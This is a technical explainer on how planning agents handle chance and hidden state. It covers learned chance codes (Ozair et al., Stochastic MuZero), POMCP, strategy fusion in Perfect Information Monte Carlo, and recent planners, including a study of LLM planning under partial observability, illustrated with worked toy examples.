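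Another of their tasks has hidden state instead of an accident. Two doors each lead to the goal in 10 steps, but one is locked. Guessing wrong adds 8 steps, so a guess takes 14 steps on average. A 2-step detour takes the agent past a switch that shows which door is open, which brings the total to 12. A planner that looks for one fixed sequence of actions cannot use this information. It would have to guess anyway, so visiting the switch appears to lengthen the trip from 14 steps to 16. When Chowdhury and colleagues gave their planner a perfect simulator and the true distances to the goal, allowing the plan to branch on what the agent would see raised its success rate from 59 to 87 per cent.

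## How can a planner branch over outcomes it cannot predict?

A backgammon program that knows the rules can give its search tree one branch for each of the 21 distinct rolls of two dice. A planner that learns its model from experience has no list of outcomes and only observes that the same action leads to different observations. Before it can branch, it needs a label for each outcome and a probability for each label. Two methods, from 2021 and 2022, learn these labels, or chance codes, for MuZero-style search. The tree then alternates between decision nodes, which branch over the agent's actions, and chance nodes, which branch over codes for the environment's responses.

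### A code for what the past did not predict

Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, trained two networks together, an encoder and a decoder:

$$k_{t+1}=\text{enc}(o_1,\dots,o_{t+1},\,a_1,\dots,a_t),\qquad \hat o_{t+1}=\text{dec}(o_1,\dots,o_t,\,a_1,\dots,a_t,\,k_{t+1}).$$

The encoder turns the next observation into a code *k*, and the decoder must reconstruct that observation from the code, the past and the action. The code therefore only needs to supply information missing from the past and the action. At the locked door, a decoder that receives only the current view and the push needs two codes, one for "opened" and one for "stayed shut". If it also receives the last three results, it doesn't need a code.

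Each code is an entry in a codebook, a list of vectors of fixed length. The encoder outputs a vector *z*, and the nearest codebook vector *e* replaces it. Training minimises

$$\ell(\hat o_{t+1},o_{t+1})+\beta\,\lVert z-e\rVert^2,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error. The second pulls the encoder's output towards the chosen entry, which it treats as fixed. Each entry separately moves towards the running average of the vectors that select it. A larger codebook can describe outcomes in more detail, but it gives the search more branches to cover.

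A planner can't use the encoder, because the encoder needs the next observation. So in a second stage of training, a transition model learns to predict the codes. It starts from the current observation and follows a sequence of alternating actions and codes. After an action it predicts a probability for every code, and after a code it predicts a probability for every action. Each time, it also predicts reward and value. The search uses only this model, so it never has to reconstruct the boards or pictures that the codes represent.

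Putting a code between two actions has the same purpose as the correction Rezende and colleagues proposed for the forest with the two bears, but their correction required a record of the agent's intentions. Ozair and colleagues compute their codes from observations and actions, so their method also works on recorded games between strangers. The code must still preserve whatever the recorded player reacted to. If both bears had the same code, the model would again learn that hugging usually goes well.

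### Neutral and hostile chance nodes

At a decision node, the search picks an action by MuZero's usual formula. At a chance node, it picks the code with the highest value of

$$\hat Q(s,k)+P(k\mid s)\,U(s,k),$$

where *P* is the predicted probability of the code and *U* is an exploration factor that shrinks as the search tries that code more often. The designer chooses the first term to suit the environment:

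- For a neutral environment, it is 0. The search then tries each code about as often as the model predicts it.
- For an adversarial environment, it is −*Q*(*s*, *k*), the negative of the agent's own value. The search increasingly concentrates on the replies that are worst for the agent.
- For a cooperative environment, it is +*Q*(*s*, *k*).

In the neutral case, the rule amounts to picking the code with the largest *P*/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of times the search has already picked that code. If two codes have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the first ten picks are exactly seven of the first code and three of the second. Independent random draws would match these proportions only on average, and Ozair and colleagues found that such draws worked less well.

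### Chess without the opponent's moves

Chess has deterministic rules and a fully visible board, so a player is uncertain only about what the opponent will do. MuZero normally avoids this difficulty because its model receives the moves of both sides, so the search tree can branch over the opponent's options as well as its own. Ozair and colleagues made chess single-player by leaving out the opponent's moves as actions in both the training data and the search. The agent sees a position, makes a move and next sees the position after the opponent's reply. The same move can therefore lead to many different positions, although an agent that knew the opponent's reply in advance could predict the next position exactly.

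They trained every agent on recorded human games, with 2.5 million from a collection called Million Base and 960,000 between players rated above 2000 on an internet chess server. The models learned to predict the players' moves and the final result. The code-based agents represented each reply as a pair of codes, one from each of two codebooks. Each codebook had 128 entries according to the main text, but 64 according to the appendix. Either size allows thousands of pairs, far more than the few dozen legal replies in a typical position.

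The main opponent was Stockfish 10, a strong conventional chess engine, running on 44 threads with 15 seconds per move. Its skill level was 15 in the main comparison and ranged from 0 to 20 in further tests. The code-based agent also played two-player MuZero and two agents without tree search. One looked one move ahead and took the move with the highest predicted value, while the other played the move a human would most likely make. Each match had 200 games, with each side playing White in half of them.

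Single-player MuZero did much worse against Stockfish than two-player MuZero, and more rounds of search per move made it weaker still. Ozair and colleagues attribute this to a model that does not account for the opponent's unseen moves. The forest example suggests how this happens. Human players choose a follow-up after seeing the opponent's reply, so a model that receives only their own moves learns how well an attack went in games where the opponent allowed it, and a longer search finds more of these attacks.

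With three times as many training steps, two-player MuZero improved slightly, but single-player MuZero won fewer games at every Stockfish level when it searched 1,200 rounds per move.

With codes and adversarial chance nodes, the agent matched the strength of two-player MuZero, although it never received an opponent's move. The two were also about equal when they played each other. A variant that also used codes in place of the agent's own later moves did just as well against Stockfish.

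The recovery depended partly on the designers' knowledge that a chess opponent is hostile. With neutral chance nodes, the agents played worse, and more search did not seem to help. The probabilities of their codes came from the replies of human players of widely varying strength, and Stockfish does not play like the average of those players. So the model could represent the right outcomes but give them the wrong probabilities for the opponent it faced.

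### Predicting the average of several corridors

Ozair and colleagues ran a test with images in DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D environment. The agent searches a maze for apples, and when it reaches one, it moves to a new random location. Much of the maze is out of view at any time, so a turn may reveal things that were impossible to predict from recent observations. The data came from about 101 million episodes of 128 steps each, recorded while another agent was learning the task.

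Each model received the first 16 frames of an unseen episode. The models that could sample then generated 1,000 continuations, and the score was the squared error of the continuation closest to what happened. A deterministic network, which can produce only one continuation, did far worse than all the sampling models. Because it was trained on squared error, it predicted the average of the possible futures, which is blurry when some futures show a wall and others show an open corridor.

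The score favours models that can guess many times, so a large gap was to be expected. The comparison with models that sampled from continuous latent variables is more informative. Those models were good at either reconstructing frames or predicting far ahead, but not both, while the discrete codes were competitive at both. The experiment tested only prediction, not planning. It used 32 codes at every step, each from a codebook of 512, which makes 2²⁸⁸ possible combinations. A tree search could sample a few of these but could not cover them all.

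### How Stochastic MuZero learns its codes

*Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* introduced Stochastic MuZero, which splits every transition into the effect of the agent's action and the environment's response. The state between the two is called the afterstate. In backgammon, it is the board after one player has moved and before the other has rolled the dice.

MuZero's representation function *h* and prediction function *f* stay as they were, and three functions replace its single dynamics function:

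$$\bar x^{k}=\varphi(x^{k},a^{k+1}),\qquad (\sigma^{k},Q^{k})=\psi(\bar x^{k}),\qquad (r^{k+1},x^{k+1})=g(\bar x^{k},c^{k+1}).$$

The function φ turns a latent state and an action into an afterstate. The function ψ predicts the afterstate's value *Q* and a probability distribution σ over the chance codes. The function *g* takes the afterstate and one code *c* and returns a reward and the next latent state. All these functions are deterministic, so the same latent state and action can lead to different outcomes only through different codes.

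During training, an encoder takes the next real observation and outputs one number for each possible code. The code is the "one-hot" vector with a 1 in the position of the largest number and 0 everywhere else. These vectors are fixed, so the codebook has no entries to learn, unlike Ozair and colleagues' codebook. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (Mononofu, 2022; Mononofu is Julian Schrittwieser's GitHub user name) gives the codebook size as 32 for all experiments.

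The system adds a chance loss to MuZero's usual loss:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big[\ell^{Q}(y_{t+k},Q^{k})+\ell^{\sigma}(c_{t+k+1},\sigma^{k})+\beta\,\lVert c_{t+k+1}-c^{e}_{t+k+1}\rVert^2\Big].$$

The first term trains the afterstate's value towards *y*, the same target used for the value of the preceding state. The second trains σ to predict the code that the encoder chose. The third is a penalty that pushes the encoder's raw output, *c*<sup>e</sup>, towards a clear choice of one code.

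The training loss has no term for reconstructing observations. The encoder's code is an input to *g*, so the encoder learns from errors in the later predictions of reward, value and policy. Two outcomes therefore get different codes only if the difference helps with those predictions. This keeps irrelevant detail out of the tree, but outcomes may also share a code if the difference between them has not yet affected any reward or decision in the training data.

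| | Ozair and colleagues | Stochastic MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| What the code helps to predict | The next observation | Rewards, values and policies |
| Order of training | Codes first, then the transition model | Everything together |
| Codes per step | Two in chess, 32 in DeepMind Lab | One of 32 |
| Choice at a chance node | By formula, neutral or adversarial | Random draw from σ |

### One simulation with two codes

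Suppose an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or enter the forest, where it will meet a bear. As before, hugging a teddy bear earns 1, hugging a grizzly earns −0.5 and running away earns 0. The model has learned one code for each bear, with probabilities of 0.7 for the teddy bear and 0.3 for the grizzly. The numbers are invented, and the example omits the discounting and value rescaling that the real program applies.

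The search has already run four rounds. It tried staying at home twice, with an average of 0.6. It also tried entering twice. The first time, ψ valued the afterstate at 0.62, and the second time, the search drew the teddy bear and *f* valued that situation at 0.90, so entering has an average of 0.76. The policy network gives each action a probability of 0.5. The fifth round goes like this:

1. At the root, both actions get the same exploration bonus, 1.25 × 0.5 × √4/(1 + 2) = 0.42. Entering scores 0.76 + 0.42 = 1.18 and staying scores 0.60 + 0.42 = 1.02, so the search enters the forest.
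2. This leads to a chance node. The search ignores values here and draws a code at random, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. It happens to draw the grizzly.
3. The tree has no node for this outcome yet. The function *g* combines the afterstate with the grizzly code and returns a reward of 0 and a new latent state, which becomes a decision node.
4. The function *f* gives the new node a policy, 0.1 for hugging and 0.9 for running, and a value of −0.05.
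5. The search passes −0.05 back up the path. The average for entering falls to (2 × 0.76 − 0.05)/3 = 0.49.

Staying at home now looks better, so the search will try it in the sixth round. Over many rounds, the effect of one unlucky draw fades. The search settles on hugging below the teddy-bear code and running below the grizzly code, so the value of entering approaches 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and the agent should enter.

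Every round adds one node, either a decision node or a chance node, so chance nodes use up part of the search budget. They also widen the tree. With about 20 legal moves and 21 dice rolls, two successive backgammon moves have 20 × 21 × 20 = 8,400 combinations, compared with 400 without dice. Stochastic MuZero trained with 1,600 rounds per move in backgammon, so it relied on its policy network to skip most of these combinations.

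### Results in 2048, backgammon and Go

The puzzle 2048 is played on a 4 × 4 grid. The player slides all the tiles in one direction, equal tiles merge, and the game then adds a new tile on a random empty cell, a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1. After a slide, at most 15 cells are empty and each can receive either tile, so there are at most 30 outcomes, and 32 codes are enough to give each outcome its own code.

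Schrittwieser's blog post *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* reports that Stochastic MuZero did far better at 2048 than ordinary MuZero and surpassed earlier programs that had the rules built in. A program by Guei soon overtook it. In *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*, Guei (2022) reports average scores of about 510,000 points for Stochastic MuZero and 625,377 for his own best program, which used lookup tables of tile patterns and a search that used the exact probabilities of new tiles. When the rules of chance are known and simple, a planner may gain little by learning them.

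In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat the Grandmaster setting of GNUbg, a strong open-source program. GNUbg looked three moves ahead and examined several million positions on average, many times more than Stochastic MuZero. Stochastic MuZero also played better with more search, whereas MuZero had played worse with more search in single-player chess. In Go, Stochastic MuZero matched the original MuZero.

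The codes are the most direct evidence that the method works as intended. In backgammon, the model spread its probability over 21 codes, which is the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go, it used only one of the 32 codes available. It was not told how much chance either game contained. Both games are favourable cases, however, because the tree branches over the opponent's moves as actions, so the codes have to account only for the dice.

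Independent evidence has been slow to appear. In 2025, Voelcker and colleagues knew of no reliable open-source replication of either MuZero or its probabilistic version. Guei did combine Stochastic MuZero with Gumbel MuZero, a variant designed to work with few search simulations, and found that the combination greatly reduced the computing resources needed to train on the game 2048. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) describes a closely related method that also alternates decision and chance nodes.

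Mononofu's pseudocode also has settings for Leduc poker, a small card game with hidden cards. There the designers supplemented chance nodes with a second network, which they trained to imitate the average of the agent's past behaviour. Each player followed that network in about nine games out of ten.

### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Newer planners have extended discrete codes from board games to simulated robots, whose actions are continuous. In *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (2025), each code represents a short sequence of actions, which keeps the search tree small.

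Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Planning with Latent Temporal Abstractions*, add memory to this design. Their simulated robots move under hidden forces that change between episodes. A planner that used only the current observation would treat the effects of these forces as random and branch over them. Their model, I-TAP, also receives the codes of recent steps, from which it can often infer the force. The search then samples several continuations only where the outcome is still uncertain.

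With the locked door, a planner that branches two ways at each of ten pushes has 1,024 sequences of results to consider. Only four of them can occur, and a planner that knows the tick needs to consider just one.

I-TAP describes each step with a stack of codes. The first code gives a rough approximation of a vector, the second approximates the remaining error, and so on. A stack of *D* codes drawn from a codebook of *K* entries allows *K*<sup>D</sup> combinations without a larger codebook. Luo and colleagues report that I-TAP matched or beat strong alternatives on deterministic, random and partly hidden versions of their tasks. The length of its memory affected its rewards and the time it took to decide.

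*CASSANDRA* (2026) handles several outcomes without chance nodes. Each node in its tree stands for a sequence of actions, and each round of search samples new outcomes, starting from the root. This keeps the tree narrow, but later actions in a plan can't depend on earlier outcomes. In the forest, with a teddy bear 70 per cent of the time, this search would value entering at 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.5) = 0.55, so the agent would stay at home. *CASSANDRA* replans after every action, which normally lets an agent react to events, but here the agent would never enter the forest and see a bear.

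A planner can also sample continuous latent states instead of codes. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that turns different samples of random noise into different possible futures. For each candidate sequence of actions, the planner samples ten futures and measures how far they are from the goal. It then subtracts a bonus proportional to their variance, which encourages the agent to look where the model is unsure.

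The bonus matters because of a property of squared distance. For a sampled latent state *z* and a goal *z*<sub>g</sub>,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert z-z_g\rVert^2=\lVert\mathbb{E}[z]-z_g\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert z-\mathbb{E}[z]\rVert^2.$$

A planner that uses a deterministic model of the average future accounts for only the first term on the right. A planner that samples futures is also penalized for the second term, the variance, so it tends to avoid unexplored places. If the goal is hidden, it may need to visit those places.

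Feng and colleagues tested this in simulated kitchens, where a robot had to reach a fixture such as the fridge. They sorted 39 episodes by how much of the goal the robot could see at the start.

| Share of the goal visible at the start | Deterministic model | Sampled futures | Sampled futures and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.5 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
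| 0.8 to 0.95 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.95 or more | 10 of 22 | 21 of 22 | 19 of 22 |

When the goal was mostly hidden, sampling alone barely helped, and the bonus accounted for nearly all of the improvement, though this result comes from only six episodes. Sampling alone helped most when the goal was almost fully visible and there was little uncertainty. Part of sampling's advantage must therefore come from something other than representing hidden state, perhaps from a model that is better trained or harder for the planner to exploit.

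In a large visual maze, the sampling planners reached the goal in 84 to 86 per cent of attempts, compared with 64.5 per cent for the deterministic planner. Giving the deterministic planner 20 times as many candidate plans raised its success rate only to 74 per cent. But when the agent was a simulated four-legged robot, which is harder to control, all the world-model planners did about equally badly, and the sampling planners succeeded in 28 to 30 per cent of attempts.

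Other recent planners use discrete codes mainly for speed. *Hydra* (2026), a robot navigation system, compares candidate paths by their codes without turning the codes back into pictures, and plans more than 500 times faster than an earlier baseline model.

*Vector-Quantized World Model* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents situations as codes and predicts a probability for each code that might come next. The planner discards all but the most probable code and looks for the shortest path to the goal. Keeping only that code was enough for a real robot arm to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with four disks, which takes 15 moves. The arm made 100 per cent progress over 18 trials after training only on random legal moves. Two leading robot models without search, trained on excerpts of up to five moves, made 5 and 3 per cent progress. In three simulated manipulation tasks, the planner beat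 the best alternative by 8 to 28 percentage points.

The Tower of Hanoi is deterministic and fully visible, and a separate controller corrects small slips as the arm moves, so a single successor for each action is usually right. However, the codes must still distinguish the puzzle's positions. In a simulated version, success stayed high with codebooks of about 250 to 2,000 entries. With much smaller codebooks, different arrangements of the disks shared a code, and the planner produced plans that the robot could not carry out.

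## Is it safe for a planner to treat hidden state as chance?

A chance node suits a die, because each roll is independent of the rolls before it. A hidden fact usually stays the same or changes by a rule, so what the agent sees at one step is evidence about the next. A planner that samples the fact independently at every step ignores this evidence.

### A fresh coin toss at every push

The locked door from the earlier example opens only on the fourth tick of a hidden four-tick clock. Each push now subtracts 0.3 from the reward, opening the door adds 1, and waiting adds nothing. If a planner's model gives every push an independent 1/4 chance of opening the door, the expected reward from each push is 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05. That figure would stay the same however many pushes failed, so the planner never pushes and gets no reward.

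A planner with a belief state learns from each failure, because a failure rules out one position of the clock.

| Push | Probability that the agent gets this far | Chance of opening, given the earlier failures | Expected gain from this push |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/4 | −0.05 |
| Second | 3/4 | 1/3 | +0.03 |
| Third | 1/2 | 1/2 | +0.20 |
| Fourth | 1/4 | 1 | +0.70 |

Weighting each gain by the probability of getting that far gives a total of +0.25. The agent pushes 2.5 times on average, which gives the same figure, 1 − 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. Once the door has opened, the agent knows the tick. It can then wait three ticks, push on the fourth and earn 0.7 in every cycle. Over 100 ticks it earns 17.05 on average, while the planner with the independent coin earns 0.

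The coin model still leads to poor plans when the penalty for pushing is smaller. With a penalty of 0.2, its planner calculates an expected gain of 0.05 per push, so it pushes at every tick and earns 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2 per cycle, while an agent that knows the tick earns 0.8.

The first push by itself loses 0.05 on average, but it is worth making because of what the agent learns from it. The value of information is the best expected total with an observation minus the best expected total without it. This value can be positive only if the observation might change a later decision.

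Evidence can also point the other way. In the building where a quarter of the doors are permanently unlocked and the rest permanently bolted, one failure means that the agent should give up on that door. An agent that can push the same door up to *n* times, and stops after a failure, expects

$$\tfrac14(0.7n)-\tfrac34(0.3)=0.175n-0.225,$$

which is negative for a single push but positive from two upwards. The coin model gives the clock and the bolted doors the same −0.05 per push, although a failure is a reason to continue in one case and to stop in the other.

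Treating the hidden clock as chance does no harm in some cases. An agent loses nothing by using a probability of 1/4 if it arrives at a random tick, may push once and must then leave. It also loses nothing if pushing carries no penalty, because it should then push at every tick whatever it knows. The same is true if something resets the clock at random before each push.

### Searching over histories with POMCP

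Exact belief updates are too slow in large environments. Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, replaced them with samples. Their algorithm, POMCP, represents a belief state by a collection of particles, each of which is one complete guess at the hidden state. It needs a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward. Each node of its search tree stands for a history. One simulation goes as follows:

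1. Draw a particle at random from the current belief.
2. At each history *h* in the tree, choose the action *a* with the highest value of

$$V(ha)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}},$$

where *V* is the average return so far, *N* counts visits and *c* sets how much the search explores. Pass the state and the action to the simulator, and follow the branch for the observation that comes back.

3. On reaching a history that is not yet in the tree, add it and play on with a simple policy, such as random actions.
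4. Update the averages along the path, and store the simulated state as a particle at each history in the tree that the simulation passed through.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average and receives a real observation. The node for that action and observation becomes the new root, and the particles stored there become the new belief.

*Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) calls the first step "root sampling", because the search draws the hidden state only at the root and keeps it for the whole simulation, whereas a fresh coin toss would draw again at each push. With 400 particles at the door, 100 for each tick, the first push opens the door in 100 simulations. The other 300 reach the history "push, failure", where the next tick is the second, third or fourth in 100 simulations each, so the next push succeeds in a third of them, although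 the program never applied Bayes' rule.

Silver and Veness proved that the search converges to the best possible values if the belief at the root is correct. A belief made of finitely many particles may be incorrect, because the real observation may match few or none of the simulated ones. A deterministic environment makes this worse, because identical particles stay identical under the same actions. Silver and Veness therefore added altered copies of existing particles in their larger tests. In Battleship, for instance, they swapped ships of different sizes and kept the new layout if it was legal.

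The first test of POMCP was Rocksample, in which a simulated Mars rover has to find out which rocks are valuable, collect those and leave. The version with 11 rocks has 247,808 states. With one second per move, POMCP scored 20.0, compared with 8.7 for a method that used the same beliefs but no search tree. SARSOP, a solver that worked from the exact probabilities, scored 21.6 after about 1,000 seconds of advance computation, and POMCP matched it with four seconds per move. The version with 15 rocks has more than 7 million states, too many for the exact solvers to handle. There, POMCP scored 15.3 and the method without a tree scored 7.6.

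In Battleship, which has about 10¹⁸ states, the only uncertainty is where the ships are. The planner POMCP sank them all more than 50 moves sooner than random play. Its search tree added little, so most of the benefit came from tracking where the ships could still be. The tree mattered more in a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, where the agent had only ten bits of sensory information per step. POMCP averaged 260 points there without expert hints, compared with 130 without the tree.

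POMCP is still commonly used. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) describes it as widely adopted, and *POrTAL* (2025) builds a newer planner on it. POMCP mainly requires a simulator, which a learning agent doesn't start with.

### The opposite error: planning as if the answer will be known

A simpler way to use sampled states is to solve each one separately, as if everything were visible, and choose the action with the best average result. Card-game programs have long used this method, called Perfect Information Monte Carlo. Frank and Basin (1996) showed in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, a study of bridge published in full in 1998, that the method must sometimes play badly, however many deals it samples. One cause is strategy fusion, in which the program uses a different strategy for each possible hidden state, although the player can't tell those states apart and has to use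 one strategy for all of them.

In the following example, one of two doors hides a prize worth 1 and the other a penalty of 1, with both arrangements equally likely. The agent can open a door, take a guaranteed 0.6 instead, or give up 0.1 to read a note identifying the prize door and then open that door.

| Option | Fresh coin toss at each step | Each arrangement solved separately | Belief state |
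|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the sure payment | **0.6** | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Open a door now | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Read the note, then open a door | −0.1 | 0.9 | **0.9** |

The planner that solves each arrangement separately finds the prize behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, so it values opening a door at 1. In reality it has to guess, and it earns 0 on average. The coin-tossing planner treats the note and the door as unrelated, so it accepts 0.6. Only the belief-state planner reads the note and earns 0.9.

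Both faulty planners refuse the note. One treats it as unrelated to the door, while the other assumes it already knows what the note would reveal. *Lifting Model Sampling for General Game Playing* attributes the second error to programs that solve sampled games separately. These programs give information zero value because every sample assumes perfect information.

POMCP also samples a complete state, but it avoids strategy fusion because it stores its averages by history. Until the agent reads the note, simulations with the prize on the left and simulations with the prize on the right pass through the same node, so they share one estimate for "open the left door", which comes to 0.

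Overestimating what an opponent knows can also make a planner too cautious. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, give a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player can leave for −0.6 or choose a hand. The opponent doesn't see the hand, so playing is worth 0 on average. A program that solves each hand separately assumes the opponent always picks the winning reply, so it values playing at −1 and leaves. Arjonilla and colleagues instead plan using what each player knows for the first *d* moves and assume full visibility after that. They prove that, for any finite game, some *d* removes strategy fusion, though a larger *d* takes more samples and computation.

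How much strategy fusion weakens play depends on the game. In *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998), separate solving got 66 per cent of a set of bridge problems right, while a method designed to avoid the error got over 95 per cent. Yet the bridge program GIB played well with separate solving. *Monte Carlo Methods*, an article in the magazine Dr. Dobb's, reports that GIB finished 12th at a 1998 contest in France, in a field that included 34 of the world's best card players. According to the article, however, GIB tends to put off important decisions and gathers information mostly by accident.

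Long, Sturtevant and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search*, explain part of this method's success. Strategy fusion leads to a wrong move only if the correct choice differs between hidden states in one part of the game and a reliably better option exists elsewhere. If the sure payment in the example were −0.5 and there were no note, opening a door would be right, even though the planner would greatly overestimate its value. Card games such as bridge and skat also reveal hidden cards with every trick, so the false assumption soon becomes nearly true. In 3,000 skat games that were still undecided with three tricks left, separate solving lost 0.42 tournament points per deal against a much more thorough method. Only about 15 per cent of games are still undecided at that stage, so the average loss across all games is 0.063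 points. Poker lacks this protection because private cards stay hidden until the end.

### Can chance codes carry a belief?

A search with learned chance codes draws a new code at every chance node, which looks like the fresh coin toss. Whether it has the same fault depends on whether the code probabilities take earlier codes into account. In Stochastic MuZero, each code helps produce the next latent state, which determines the next code probabilities. The network can therefore give "opened" a probability of 1/4 at first, 1/3 after one "stayed shut" code and 1/2 after two.

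Silver and Veness's proof explains why this could be enough. One can turn any POMDP into an ordinary MDP by treating each history as a state. If *b*<sub>h</sub> is the belief after history *h*, action *a* leads to observation *o* with probability

$$\Pr(o\mid h,a)=\sum_{s}\sum_{s'}b_h(s)\,T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o).$$

Every policy has the same value in both versions. Simulated histories also have the same distribution whether the simulator keeps one hidden state throughout or draws each observation from these probabilities. Treating hidden state as chance is therefore exact if the probabilities depend on the whole history. The mistake in the coin model was to assume the pushes were independent.

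A sequence of actions and codes can stand in for the simulated part of the history, on three conditions:

- The codes preserve every difference between observations that is evidence about the hidden state and could affect a decision.
- The latent state retains what matters from the earlier actions and codes, and the model has learned accurate probabilities for such sequences.
- The latent state at the root already reflects what the agent really saw and did before the search began.

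Stochastic MuZero may not meet the first condition, because it learns its codes only by predicting rewards, values and policies. If the agent reads a note and opens a door two steps later, the reward depends on the note, so the model predicts the reward better if it gives the two possible notes different codes. If the door is 50 steps away and training runs the model for only five steps, the model isn't trained to predict that reward from the note. The value and policy targets can still lead the model to give the notes different codes, but only once the agent has begun to act on the note. Ozair and colleagues train their codes to help reconstruct the observation, so learning them doesn't depend on the agent using the note first.

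The second condition also depends on how many steps the training loss covers. Finding the right tick takes at most four pushes, which fits within five steps. With a 20-tick clock, the agent might need 20 pushes, and a five-step loss doesn't directly test the probabilities that far ahead.

If the root has merged the states, a perfect model inside the tree can make the agent worse off. Suppose the representation function receives only the current view of the door, but the rest of the model is exact. The search starts from a probability of 1/4, correctly raises it after each imagined failure and finds that looking for the tick is worth +0.25, so the agent pushes. The root doesn't record whether the push succeeded, so the next search starts from 1/4 again and gives the same result. The agent therefore pushes at every tick and earns 1 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2 per cycle, whereas the planner with the independent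 coin stayed at 0.

The note causes a similar loop if the agent's representation is the same before and after reading it. Each search selects reading the note as the first action, so the agent keeps reading it, losing 0.1 each time, and never opens a door. The plan would be correct if the agent remembered what it read.

More search cannot fix this, because the evidence is missing before the search starts. The agent needs some memory outside the tree. POMCP keeps it in the particles it carries over to the new root, and I-TAP keeps it in the codes of recent steps. In principle, a code-based planner could also encode the real observation, follow that code to its node in the old tree and continue from the latent state there. Errors in the latent state would then build up over successive real steps.

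### Language models that plan around missing facts

Language models can also guess the missing facts and plan as if the guesses were true. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares this "aggressive" approach with a "conservative" one, in which the model plans only as far as the known facts allow, makes new observations and then extends the plan.

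The experiments used two text worlds with deterministic rules, with 100 problems in each. In Coin Collector, the agent knows which of nine rooms holds a coin but not how the rooms connect. In a version of the household test ALFWorld, it has to move an object to a given place in a five-room home without knowing where the object is or how the rooms connect. The models were Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each worked either as a planner, which writes the actions itself, or as a formalizer, which describes the problem in a formal language for a conventional planning program to solve.

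Some aggressive agents in Coin Collector also received ten statistics about the maps. One was that room 2 lies directly east of room 1 in 86 per cent of cases. The table gives the range over the three models for planners that could not see the map. An attempt fails when the world rejects an action. All these planners solved 99 or 100 per cent of the problems.

| Planner | Failed attempts per problem | Model calls per problem |
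|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.00–0.09 | 4.23–4.45 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 2.61–3.10 | 3.61–4.09 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.47–1.62 | 2.47–2.62 |
| Aggressive at first, then conservative, with statistics | 1.01–1.09 | 2.71–2.99 |

Early commitment did worst when the model had no statistics to base its guesses on, adding about three failures per problem and saving less than one call. It also did worse on longer routes, because a longer plan relies on more guesses. The aggressive planner without statistics failed 1.9 times on average when the coin was two moves away and 4.2 times when it was five or six away, while the conservative planner stayed below 0.1 throughout. Even good statistics don't make a long plan safe. If a route depends on three independent connections that are each right 84 per cent of the time, the route exists only 59 per cent of the time.

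In a comparison without language models, a conventional search program that invented the missing connections and planned all the way to the coin took 13.6 actions on average. A program that always went to the nearest unvisited room took 7.2, and the shortest possible routes averaged 4.1.

Huang and colleagues also found that aggressive formalizers treated likely connections almost as facts. Gemini-3-Flash had 0.79 failures per problem that contradicted information it already had when it was given the statistics, compared with 0.47 without them. In some of these cases, it restored a connection that was likely in general, even though its earlier observations had shown that the connection was absent. A belief update would have reduced that connection's probability to zero.

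The household results were similar for planners. With DeepSeek-Flash, the aggressive planner failed 2.8 times per problem and needed 3.8 calls, while the conservative one failed 1.3 times and needed 5.7 calls. The formalizers had trouble solving the problems. Qwen3.8-27B solved 26 per cent as an aggressive formalizer and 30 per cent as a conservative one, so we can learn little about commitment from their failure counts.

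The conservative agents never received the statistics, so part of the aggressive agents' saving may come from better information rather than from committing early. The study did not test a language model that used the statistics to decide where to look first, which would be closer to what a belief-state planner does. The statistics also came from the test problems themselves, so they were exactly right, which real background knowledge rarely is.

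Whether aggressive or conservative planning is better depends on how much a failed attempt counts against a model call. On the Coin Collector averages, the aggressive planner without statistics does better only if a failure counts as less than about 0.05 to 0.3 of a model call, depending on the model. With statistics, it does better if a failure counts as less than about 1.1 to 1.4 calls. Failures did little harm in these worlds, because a rejected action changed nothing and showed the agent that its guess was wrong. Huang and colleagues recommend conservative planning where mistakes are harmful or irreversible, as in an automated laboratory.

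## How can a learner discover that two situations only look the same?

A planner can keep a belief about a hidden clock only if it knows the clock exists. A learner in front of the locked door starts with only a list of pushes and results, and has to work out from it whether the closed door it keeps seeing is really four different situations.

No finite list of outcomes can show for certain whether an environment is random or has hidden state. Suppose the door has opened on every fourth of 100 pushes. A lock that rolls a four-sided die would produce this list with probability (1/4)²⁵ × (3/4)⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁵. A four-tick clock with an unknown starting point would produce it with probability 1/4. The clock is a far better explanation, but the die remains possible. An irregular list is just as ambiguous, because by Armstrong's equivalence it always has a deterministic explanation if the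 hidden state may be as long as the list.

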